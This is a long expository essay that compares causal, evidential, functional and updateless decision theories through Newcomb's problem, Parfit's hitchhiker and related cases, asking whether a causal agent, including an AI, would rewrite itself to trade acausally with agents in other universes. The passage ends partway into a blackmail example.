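# Would a Causal Decision Theorist Correct Itself? Self-Modification, Prediction and Trade with Agents in Other Universes

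## What are the decision theories, and what is the claim?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that the agent should pick the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that the agent should pick the act that, taken as evidence, would lead it to expect the best outcome. In most situations the same act is best by both standards, because an act usually correlates only with the things it causes. The two standards favor different acts when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. In many such cases an agent that follows CDT does worse than agents that follow other theories, so it may have a reason, by its own causal standard, to change how it makes decisions. It is much less clear how widely that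 reason applies, and in particular whether it applies to dealings with agents in other universes, whom the CDT agent can neither affect nor observe.

### Newcomb's problem and the twins

The best-known case on which the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. In the version given by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right about 99% of such choices put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing").

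| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Write a for an act, s for a state of the world (here, box B full or box B empty) and U(a, s) for the value of doing a in s. An evidential agent ranks its acts by

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

where P(s | a) is the probability of the state given the news that the agent does a. A causal agent ranks them by

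V(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · U(a, s)

where do(a) stands for reaching into the world and setting the act to a, while leaving everything upstream of the act as it was. Setting the act in this way can change the probability only of what lies downstream.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way the agent chooses. For the evidential agent, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box. The causal agent reasons that box B is already full or already empty, so P(s | do(a)) is the same for both acts. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the causal agent's choice. A causal agent that knows it tends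 to two-box will put p at about 0.01. It then expects $11,000 from taking both boxes and believes it would get only $10,000 by taking one.

This matters even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability q, the evidential agent takes one box whenever q is above 0.5005. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times larger than the sum the agent gives up.

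The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem but needs no predictor. Two agents who reason in the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must either cooperate, which gives the other $1,000,000, or defect, which keeps $1,000 for itself. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the numbers in the table above, with "the twin cooperates" in place of "box B is full", and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are essentially the same. A causal agent defects, because its choice cannot change the twin's and defecting adds $1,000 either way. The twin reasons the same way, so both get $1,000. An evidential agent cooperates. If its twin makes the matching choice 99% of the time, it expects $990,000 from cooperating and $11,000 from defecting,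 as in Newcomb's problem.

EDT faces difficult cases too. Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem (1980) is set in an imaginary world where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. It gives up the pleasure of smoking without protecting itself from the cancer. A causal agent smokes, and most people think that is the right choice. Cases like this are a large part of CDT's appeal.

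### What an updateless theory adds

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory that would take one box and also smoke. They proposed functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere that function is computed. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work and one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent computes the same function as the agent, so an FDT agent treats the content of box B as varying with its choice and takes only that box. The lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision function, so the agent treats whether it gets cancer as fixed and smokes.

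Updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of theories closely related to FDT, also counts everything that depends on the agent's algorithm. Unlike a CDT or EDT agent, a UDT agent chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation it might make. It ranks policies from the standpoint it had before any of those observations, then follows the highest-ranked one even when its later observations favour a different act.

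In Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem, this last feature changes nothing, because the agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses. The policy of one-boxing scores $990,000 and the policy of two-boxing $11,000, as they did for EDT. The feature matters if box B is transparent too. It also matters in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he expects to be paid once they reach town. According to *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a causal agent in this situation dies in the desert.

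### Trade without contact

An agent that takes into account what others predict about it can, in principle, trade with agents it will never meet. *Acausal Trade*, a LessWrong reference entry, defines acausal trade as an arrangement in which two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they may be unable to communicate with or affect each other and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. (LessWrong is a web forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, where much of this literature first appeared.) The agents can't use reputation, retaliation or courts to enforce the bargain. It holds because each can predict the other well enough to make its own cooperation depend on that prediction.

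The idea of acausal trade developed in stages from the prisoner's dilemma. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "superrationality" for the way players who know that they all reason alike might converge on the choice that is best if everybody makes it. In one of his examples, twenty strangers can each ask for a billion-dollar prize, but a player gets it only if nobody else asks. If they all reason identically, each does best by asking with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins. Gary Drescher extended the idea to agents that are merely similar and can infer from their own choice what the other will probably do. Acausal trade doesn't require similarity either. The partners may have quite different goals and minds, as long as each can work out, by simulation or argument, how the other would choose.

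In a simple example, one agent lives in universe A and wants triangles, while another lives in universe B and wants spheres. Each can give up 1 unit of what it values and use the freed resources to produce 3 units of what the other values. Such unequal rates are plausible because universe A, for example, might be rich in something that is ideal for making spheres but of little use for making triangles. The agent in universe A receives the following payoffs:

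| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

If both cooperate, each is 2 units better off than if both defect. But whatever the partner does, the agent gets 1 unit more by defecting, so a causal agent defects. An evidential agent considers how much more likely the partner is to cooperate given that it cooperates itself. It cooperates if that difference in probability, multiplied by 3, exceeds the 1 unit it gives up, so the difference must be more than one third. If the partner tries to match the agent's choice and predicts it correctly with probability q, the condition becomes q > 2/3. This is much stricter than the 0.5005 threshold in Newcomb's problem, because the gain is only three times what the agent gives up. A vague resemblance between two minds might therefore be enough to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem but not enough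 to justify this trade.

### The claim

In *Help me understand: how do multiverse acausal trades work?* (1 September 2025), Aram Ebtekar asked LessWrong readers whether such trades make sense. He had heard that AI safety researchers ought to consider them across a "Tegmarkian" multiverse, named after the physicist Max Tegmark, who hypothesized that every mathematical structure exists as its own universe. One of his doubts was that natural selection within a universe should eventually eliminate agents that spend resources on partners elsewhere. The other was that for every universe where an agent is rewarded for some act, there is another where it is rewarded for refraining, and there is no objective way to decide which should get more weight.

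In a discussion of whether such trades bear on the design of AI systems, the commenter mako yass doubted that designers need to avoid building an AI that starts out with CDT, because it will "usually correct its decision theory later on". In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller knows after the rescue that nobody is examining him any more and he can safely cheat. An agent trading with a partner in another universe cannot wait for the partner to comply and then defect, because it never sees the partner comply and their actions have no order in time. All it knows is that the partner will comply only if the partner works out that "it is your nature to comply in kind".

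This is a forum comment of a few sentences, hedged with "I'm not sure" and a question mark, so it would be unfair to read it as a proof. It is still worth examining because it concisely states an idea that is easy to find persuasive. The idea holds only if four things are true.

The trade above requires the sphere-lover in universe B to predict the triangle-lover's choice correctly more than two thirds of the time. Another participant in Ebtekar's thread objected that nobody knows how many agents exist beyond our causal influence, or what share of them would trade. mako yass replied that trade does not need certainty, and that an advanced civilisation could become confident enough by simulating the histories of other civilisations, or by surveying the technological species within its reach and extrapolating. That may be true, but it is a conjecture about capacities that nobody has yet.

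The agent also has to gain from being the sort of agent that others expect to cooperate, and being predictable does not guarantee that. If the partner would make triangles regardless, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner would never make any, the agent gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. The agent has a reason to be a cooperator only if the partner's choice depends on what it predicts the agent will do, since a predictable cooperator then gets 2 and a predictable defector gets 0. The remark about complying "in kind" supplies this condition, so the claim depends on how many partners actually choose this way.

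Then the agent has to be able to change how it decides, and something has to lead it to do so while it is still a causal agent. In Newcomb's problem this is easy to grant. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal agent a binding precommitment to take one box, before the predictor has made up her mind. It would leap at the offer, because binding itself now causes her to predict one-boxing, and that raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. Offered a similar precommitment not to smoke in the lesion problem, the same agent would refuse, since no promise of that kind causes the lesion to go away. Causal reasoning can therefore recommend its own replacement, at least for some purposes. (Deliberate rewriting is not the only way for an agent to change. It might think the philosophy through and conclude that CDT is mistaken, or a process of training or selection might alter it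 without its having any say.)

Last, the change has to cover partners in other universes, and this is where the claim is most open to doubt. Precommitting to one-box is attractive because the commitment affects the prediction. But nothing the triangle-lover does to its own code can affect a forecast in universe B. If it adds up the causal effects of becoming an agent that makes spheres for strangers, it finds that it would lose 1 and gain nothing. So it is an open question whether Son-of-CDT, the decision procedure that a causal agent would install in itself if it could rewrite itself freely, would make that trade, even if it would one-box.

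The word "correct" is also ambiguous. The comment could be a forecast that an AI which starts out causal will usually end up deciding in some other way, or a verdict that the later way of deciding is right and CDT was an error. Many philosophers who defend two-boxing would accept something like the forecast and reject the verdict. James Joyce answers the complaint that two-boxers end up poor by saying that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. That reply is consistent with a rational agent making itself irrational for a large enough fee. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* discusses a version of this debate in which the two-boxer Rachel envies the one-boxer Irene's disposition, which got the million into the box, but not her choice. Given that disposition, Rachel would still like to surprise everybody by taking both boxes. The essay also describes Joe, whose neighbour Tom straps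 on a bomb and threatens to blow them both up unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe complies, and later takes a pill that gives him a transparent disposition to ignore threats whatever the consequences. Taking the pill may well be sensible, but it does not follow that it would be sensible to refuse to shine someone's shoes when refusing would set off a bomb.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They point out that the predictor responds to which act the agent will choose, not how it arrives at the choice, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the money. If they are right, an agent that switches from two-boxing to one-boxing has corrected a mistake. Even then, a particular causal agent might never switch, because it would decide whether to modify itself by the standard it has now, not the one it ought to have.

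## What do Parfit's hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb show?

The claim about self-correction depends on a contrast with Parfit's hitchhiker, who can safely cheat the driver after the rescue. He already has the benefit when he chooses whether to pay for it, and so does the agent in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Causal and evidential agents refuse to pay in both cases, and because others can foresee the refusal, these agents rarely get the benefit.

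### Stranded in the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit tells the story in the first person in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he stops the only other driver, a stranger. He offers a great reward for a lift home, but he can't pay until they arrive. Parfit supposes that he is "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He also supposes that he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger knows it too, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

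Parfit argues that the hitchhiker can't get home by deciding to pay, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. If he is able to make that decision, he must already believe that he will sometimes act against his own interests, and then he is no longer the person in the story.

His inability to lie also matters. Parfit points out that it might be best of all to seem trustworthy while secretly breaking promises whenever that is advantageous. A good liar may therefore have no reason to become trustworthy, but someone who can't hide his intentions gains by doing so.

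In Yudkowsky and Soares's higher-stakes version, the agent is dying, and being left behind would cost it the equivalent of $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town. She cannot enforce payment once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

### The same problem with boxes

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see whether box B holds the million before choosing. The predictor put the money there if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing it full. The problem is older than Gary Drescher's 2006 book, although Yudkowsky and Soares credit it to him. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, described a variant in which the subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and then chooses whether to take the thousand as well. Greene (2018), in *Success-First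 Decision Theories*, quotes the passage and warns that Parfit uses "transparent" to describe a person whom others can predict, not a box one can see into.

The words "on seeing it full" are needed to keep the problem consistent. Suppose the predictor instead filled box B whenever she expected the agent to end up taking one box, and the agent followed the rule "take one box if and only if B is empty". If she predicted one-boxing, she would fill B and the agent would take both boxes. If she predicted two-boxing, she would leave B empty and the agent would take one. She would be wrong either way, so the problem could not stipulate that she is accurate. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids this by making the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule, which fixes what it would do after each possible observation.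 The predictor considers only what the rule prescribes when B is full.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem is equivalent to the hitchhiker's. Their figures bear this out:

| | Transparent Newcomb | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets the benefit and gives up $1,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| Agent gets the benefit and keeps the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Agent doesn't get the benefit | $1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

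Every amount in the middle column is $1,001,000 more than the one to its right. Adding the same sum to every outcome can't change which choice is better, so an agent that cares only about these amounts should treat the two problems alike.

Many people nevertheless think that the traveller should pay but that the person facing two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the framing is responsible. One story draws attention to death in the desert and the other to a pile of money within reach, and it also seems wrong to betray someone who has just saved your life. If people are responding to the sense of betrayal, they may be valuing something that the table leaves out.

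### Why seeing the money changes an evidential agent's choice

A causal agent takes both boxes whether B is opaque or transparent. If B is transparent and the agent sees a million dollars in it, its choice can't remove the money, so it compares $1,000,000 for taking only B with $1,001,000 for taking both.

An evidential agent, which takes one box when B is opaque, changes its choice. Once it has made an observation o, it ranks its acts by

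V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a, o) · U(a, s)

If o is the sight of the full box, the probability that B is full is 1 for both acts. Taking only box B gives the agent no further evidence that it is full, so the evidential agent takes both boxes. Likewise, once the hitchhiker is in town, paying gives him no further evidence that he has survived, so an evidential hitchhiker doesn't pay.

MacDermott and his colleagues draw this as a graph, with one arrow from the agent's decision rule to its decision and another from the rule to the prediction. In the opaque case, the agent can infer something about its rule from its decision, and from that something about the prediction and hence about the money. When the agent sees the prediction's result directly, this inference adds nothing.

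This is a serious problem for anyone who defends EDT on the grounds that its followers end up rich. Greene points out that they end up richer than followers of CDT in the standard Newcomb problem, but just as poor in the transparent one.

### The value of a binding promise

With a 99% accurate predictor, it is easy to work out what the refusal costs. A causal or evidential agent that is free to choose will take both boxes if it finds B full. The predictor nearly always foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent expects $11,000, as a two-boxer does when B is opaque. (MacDermott and colleagues also give $11,000, though the sum in their footnote leaves out the thousand in box A when B is full and comes to $10,990.)

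Now suppose the agent has bound itself in advance to take only box B if B is full. The predictor foresees this 99% of the time and fills the box. When she makes a mistake and leaves it empty, the promise doesn't apply, so the agent can still take the thousand:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10 = $990,010

The promise is therefore worth $979,010. It is worth the same in the hitchhiker case if the driver is equally likely to misread an honest traveller and a dishonest one. A traveller who would pay expects to lose $10,990, compared with $990,000 for one who wouldn't. With these stakes, the promise is worth making even if the predictor is much less accurate, as long as she is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

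The agent's preferences about the promise then change in a predictable way. Before the prediction, a causal agent would pay up to $979,010 to be bound. Once it is looking at a full box, it would pay up to $1,000 to be released. It hasn't changed its goals, and it knew all along that it would feel this way. This is what decision theorists mean by time inconsistency. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency and regard it as rational. (An agent that expects to meet many such predictors might prefer to rewrite its way of deciding once instead of making a separate promise for each.)

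Causal and evidential agents stop wanting the promise at different times. A causal agent stops wanting it once the predictor has decided, because the promise can no longer affect what she does. An evidential agent still wants the promise until it looks at the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an agent would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor takes the blindfold into account, the agent is back in the opaque version of the problem, where it takes one box and expects $990,000. A causal agent has no use for a blindfold because it would take both boxes while wearing one.

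### Acting as though one had promised

An agent can get the same $990,010 without any means of binding itself, provided that it predictably acts as it would have promised to act. That is how updateless theories handle the problem. A UDT agent has four policies to compare, and with a 99% accurate predictor their values are as follows:

| If B is full | If B is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
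| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

The agent adopts the highest-ranked policy and sticks to it when it sees the million. It believes what it sees, but doesn't use that information to compare the policies again.

An FDT agent also leaves the thousand behind. It treats the contents of box B as varying with its choice, as it does when the box is opaque, so it associates taking both boxes with getting less money, even while it can see the money.

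MacDermott and his colleagues show that a causal or evidential agent needs two changes to behave this way. It has to choose a decision rule instead of an act, and it has to make that choice without conditioning on what it has observed. The first change alone would not affect what the agent does. If it takes as given that box B is full, the rule "take both if B is full" beats the rule "take only B if B is full" by $1,000, just as taking both boxes beats taking only B.

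A causal agent can make both changes and still count only ordinary physical causes. The paper calls the result updateless CDT. It takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because the agent's decision rule is among the causes of the prediction. But it still defects in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because the twins' rules have a common source and neither rule causes the other. An FDT agent cooperates because it treats both rules as the output of one function. However, MacDermott and his colleagues concede that nobody can yet say how an agent would discover such logical dependence by observation or experiment.

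### Paying after a known loss

The hitchhiker who pays has been rescued, and the agent that leaves the thousand dollars behind gets a million. Counterfactual mugging is a harder case because the agent that pays gets nothing in return. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 had the coin landed tails. The agent knows that the coin has landed tails and must decide whether to pay.

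Before the toss, if the predictor is always right, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. With a fallible predictor, paying is still the better policy if she is right more than 50.5% of the time. A causal agent with advance notice would therefore bind itself to pay. If it hasn't done so, it refuses when she asks, since paying costs $100 and can't change how the coin landed. An evidential agent refuses too, because it already knows that the coin landed tails. A UDT agent pays, and so does an FDT agent that chooses whole policies.

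Ordinary decency could be enough to get the hitchhiker out of the desert, because if he were honest or grateful, he would pay the driver, and she would see that in his face. But the agent facing the mugging has made no promise and received no favour. To collect the $4,950, it needs a commitment that still holds after it learns that the bargain turned out badly for it and that it would have received the $10,000 only if events had gone differently. So an agent might correct itself enough to deal honestly with people who have helped it and still refuse to pay in the mugging.

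### The safe moment to cheat

Once in town, the hitchhiker can refuse to pay without losing the ride, because the driver has already given it. Likewise, an agent that sees that box B is full can take both boxes without losing what is in B. An agent that updates on what it sees will do these things if it gets the chance, but it seldom does, because the driver or predictor usually foresees its choice. With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent that would take both boxes finds box B full only once in a hundred times.

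This supports part of the contrast mako yass drew. If an agent can never learn whether its partner has complied, it never reaches the point at which an evidential agent switches from cooperating to defecting. The opaque and transparent boxes differ in the same way for EDT.

A causal agent, however, cheats because its act doesn't affect what the other party does, and that reason remains when there is no safe moment. It takes both boxes when B is opaque, and it defects against a twin whose choice it can't see. Even the updateless version of CDT, which doesn't exploit the safe moment in transparent Newcomb, defects against the twin. So the absence of a safe moment isn't enough to make a causal agent cooperate. In the hitchhiker's case, a causal agent has a reason to change because the change can affect what the driver sees in its face.

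### Is it a mistake to pay?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that someone who sees a million dollars in box B does better by following CDT, and leaving with $1,001,000, than by following FDT, and leaving with $1,000,000. He makes the same point about blackmail. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are sure that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because people who predictably refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this recommendation "insane", since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to have been. By the same argument, the hitchhiker should keep his $1,000 once he is in town.

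An agent in this position does gain by taking both boxes. But suppose that a hundred agents who would take both boxes and a hundred who would take only a full box B all face the 99% accurate predictor. On average, one of the first hundred leaves with $1,001,000 and the other ninety-nine leave with $1,000 each. Of the second hundred, ninety-nine leave with $1,000,000 each and one leaves with $1,000. Schwarz instead compares two agents who both see a full box. He grants that FDT agents often do better on average in such a population, as long as they are purely selfish, but he doesn't think these averages determine which choice is rational.

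Greene describes the disagreement as one about what to vary in an experiment. If we vary only the act and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If we vary the agent's decision theory and let the predictor respond to it, the theories that recommend taking one box yield far more. Both results follow from the description of the problem, so neither side can settle the disagreement by citing the payoffs.

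Defenders of policy choice must also show that if it is beneficial to have a policy, it is rational to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had. Parfit rejects inferences of this kind. He imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is not. Parfit likewise thinks that people whom others can read have good reason to become trustworthy, but that this doesn't show it is rational for them to keep a promise when doing so would be worse for them. The robbery shows that the inference can fail. It is less clear that it fails for the hitchhiker, because the driver is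 looking for his willingness to pay, whereas the drugged man's irrational acts are a side effect of a useful state.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reaches a view close to Parfit's. He accepts that someone who knows Newcomb's problem is coming, and can commit to one-boxing before the prediction, should do so. In his view, when such a person later takes one box, they will be carrying out a plan like an automaton rather than making a decision.

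He is more doubtful about committing oneself without knowing which problems lie ahead. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in an opaque box if and only if she finds that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge case itself. If the demon makes no mistakes, agents disposed to one-box in the original problem get $1,000 and those disposed to two-box get $1,001,000. A one-boxing disposition therefore costs $1,000,000 in this case and gains $999,000 in the original, so an agent that thought it equally likely to meet either predictor would do slightly better to remain a two-boxer.

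A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that situations like the original are common and those like the Revenge are rare. People often decide whether to trust others by judging their character, and few reward those they expect to cheat. Schwarz wondered how much of this depends on measuring success in money. People also care about others, their integrity and their reputation, so a causal agent with ordinary human concerns might pay the driver anyway. Such concerns would explain much everyday trustworthiness, but not why someone would leave a thousand dollars in a box when taking it would hurt nobody.

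If the commenter is right about how people behave, an agent that deals with people has good evidence that a trustworthy disposition will benefit it. It would need comparable evidence about partners in other universes. Ebtekar's doubt is that for every universe where an act is rewarded, there is another where refraining is rewarded. This amounts to the worry that Newcomb's Revenge might be as common in other universes as Newcomb's problem.

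## What would a causal agent turn itself into?

If a causal agent rewrites its way of deciding once, instead of making a promise for each predictor, the result is Son-of-CDT. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes it as a hybrid that acts like FDT towards some predictors and like ordinary CDT towards others. It treats them differently because the original agent chose it by causal standards, under which changing how one decides is useful only for what the change causes.

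### The day before the copying

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* illustrates this with a donation game for twenty players. Each player can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. Yet the players get $38 each if they all cooperate and only $5 each if they all defect.

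One morning a perfectly reliable being tells the agent that it will make nineteen atom-by-atom copies of the agent that night. The next day, the agent and its copies will play the game for a thousand times the usual stakes. The being leaves the agent a short book on how to use self-hypnosis to commit oneself to any action.

Suppose the agent follows CDT and doesn't care how much its copies win. If it does nothing, all twenty players will defect and it will get $5,000. If it hypnotises itself before nightfall, it causes the copies to be created already committed to cooperating, and it gets $38,000. The book is worth $33,000 to it. The next morning the book is worthless, because the copies already exist and a player who hypnotised itself into cooperating would only lose $5,000.

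Giving the copies a chance to rewrite themselves would not make them cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent can rewrite itself at time 1. Somebody copies it at time 2, both copies can rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play each other at time 4. At time 1 a causal agent turns itself into a cooperator, because it expects to get 2 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. If it misses that chance, neither copy rewrites itself at time 3, because each treats the other's rewriting as independent of its own, even though they run the same code and will certainly do the same thing.

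The agent wants the same things at time 3 as at time 1, but its choice could affect both players at time 1 and can affect only one of them at time 3. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of working out what would happen under each option. A causal agent's optimization target changes over time, which produces the time inconsistency seen in the transparent Newcomb problem.

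### Fixing the point of view

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) considers a patch that tells a causal agent to take only box B if it ever faces Newcomb's problem. If the predictor hasn't yet examined the agent, the agent prefers the patch to no change, just as it would welcome a binding promise. But Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that the agent would install this patch, because it might prefer a third algorithm to both. He also says he has never seen a formal framework for comparing the expected utilities of abstract decision algorithms.

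The agent would be comparing what Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns an act to every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's beliefs, its values and the acts open to it. Meacham imagines an agent that can bind itself to any such strategy at any time. Binding is itself an act open to the agent, and it has the same outcome that following the strategy would have had.

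For a causal agent, then, choosing a successor is an ordinary choice with a very long list of options. Suppose it can rewrite itself at time t and will face one choice afterwards. Let π be the policy it might install, o what it observes before the later choice, π(o) the act that π assigns to that observation, and s the features of the world that the later act can't change, such as the contents of the boxes. The agent ranks policies by

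Vₜ(π) = Σₛ,ₒ Pₜ(s, o | do(π)) · U(π(o), s)

where Pₜ is its probability at time t and do(π) stands for installing π while leaving everything upstream as it was.

The policy appears twice in this sum. It determines the later act, π(o), which a causal agent would care about anyway. It can also change the probability of s, because somebody may read the policy after time t and fill or empty a box in response. The agent at time t counts this second effect because its choice of policy can still influence s, whereas an unmodified CDT agent choosing later ignores it because s is already settled.

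The best policy by this measure is the one that always prescribes whatever the agent at time t would have wanted it to do. In Oesterheld's wording, the agent adopts the rule "do what I, at time step t, would have precommitted to do" in the situation it is now in. He credits the idea to Yudkowsky, Meacham, and Soares and Fallenstein. Soares and Fallenstein describe the same procedure as optimizing from then on by the causal counterfactuals that the agent would have constructed at time t. Since t stays fixed, the drift stops. The agent doesn't need to list the predictors it might meet or write an exception for each, because it can work out what the earlier agent would have wanted when a problem arises. (This is a limited kind of updatelessness, since the standpoint from which the agent judges its policies is only as old as the rewrite.)

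### Two predictors and one rewrite

Arbital illustrates the result with an agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and faces two separate Newcomb problems at 9. One predictor scans the agent's brain at 6, and the other scans it at 8. Both predictors are always right, and the first can foresee any changes the agent makes to itself at 7.

Let p be the agent's probability at 7 that the first predictor's box is full. That predictor has already taken her scan, so nothing the agent installs can change p. The second predictor will read whatever the agent installs. The agent has four policies to compare:

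| Policy installed at 7 | Value as calculated at 7 | What agents with this policy receive |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes in both problems (unmodified CDT) | $1,000,000 × p + $2,000 | $2,000 |
| One-box only for the 8 a.m. predictor (Son-of-CDT) | $1,000,000 × p + $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One-box for both predictors | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| One-box only for the 6 a.m. predictor | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

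Son-of-CDT gets $1,000 more than the consistent one-boxer whatever p is. It also takes the money in the first predictor's transparent box, which the agent sees no reason to leave behind. If the agent has worked out what it is about to do, it will set p to 0 and expect $1,001,000 from Son-of-CDT and $1,000,000 from consistent one-boxing. It leaves out the $2,000,000 in the right-hand column because only an agent that was already going to become a consistent one-boxer at 6 a.m. receives that sum.

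The 6 a.m. predictor is as well informed as her colleague. As Arbital points out, both expect to face the same algorithm at 9. They differ only in whether what the agent does at 7 can still affect what they find.

The ranking stays the same if both predictors are right only 99% of the time. An unmodified causal agent then expects $22,000 and a consistent one-boxer $1,980,000. Son-of-CDT still expects $1,001,000, as it would at any accuracy the two predictors share, because its expected gain from the first predictor's mistakes equals its expected loss from the second's.

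Arbital's agent treats copies of itself in the same way. It would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a selfish clone made after 7 and defect against one made before 7. At 7, the earlier clone also gains the power to rewrite itself and turns itself into exactly the same kind of agent, but the two still defect against each other.

The same distinction applies to the counterfactual mugging from the last section. Oesterheld notes that a causal agent would bind itself to pay the $100 only if the predictor's model comes from a future version of the agent. If the model is older, the agent declines even before the coin is tossed, because binding itself would cost $50 on average and couldn't improve its chance of receiving the $10,000.

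### Effects rather than dates

The clock times are shorthand for whether the rewrite causally influences the prediction. Suppose a predictor scans the agent at 6 a.m. but doesn't look at the scan and make her prediction until noon. The rewrite at 7 can't change the scan, so Son-of-CDT takes both of her boxes. If a second predictor scans the modified agent and also makes her prediction at noon, Son-of-CDT takes only box B, even though both predictors may have reached the same conclusion by the same reasoning.

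Distance can have the same effect as an old scan. If a predictor is so far away that no signal from the rewrite can reach her before she decides, the rewrite can't influence her, even if she decides long after it. Oesterheld therefore concludes that a causal agent's precommitments don't in general require it to cooperate with agents elsewhere in a multiverse.

Whether a causal agent would install FDT depends on which agent the predictor examines. If she examines the successor, the causal agent has reason to install FDT, because an FDT agent does better in Newcomb's problem and the causal agent wants its successor to do well. If she relies on a scan of the causal agent itself, it believes its choice of successor won't affect her prediction, so it prefers a successor that takes the extra $1,000.

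An agent may not know which sort of predictor it will meet. Suppose a predictor has an old scan but might, with probability r, examine the agent again before she fills the box. With Newcomb's payoffs, a policy of one-boxing with this predictor gains an expected $1,000,000 × r and gives up $1,000, so a causal agent would install it if r were above one in a thousand. Son-of-CDT would therefore take one box in many cases where the predictor probably used old information.

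### Blackmail with an old copy

The remaining gap could be expensive. Soares and Fallenstein describe a rich artificial agent that plays the stock market, and an honest researcher who can perfectly predict any agent whose source code she has. She has built a computer virus that, once released, will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million within a day. She is very averse to risk and will release the virus only if she is confident that the agent will pay.

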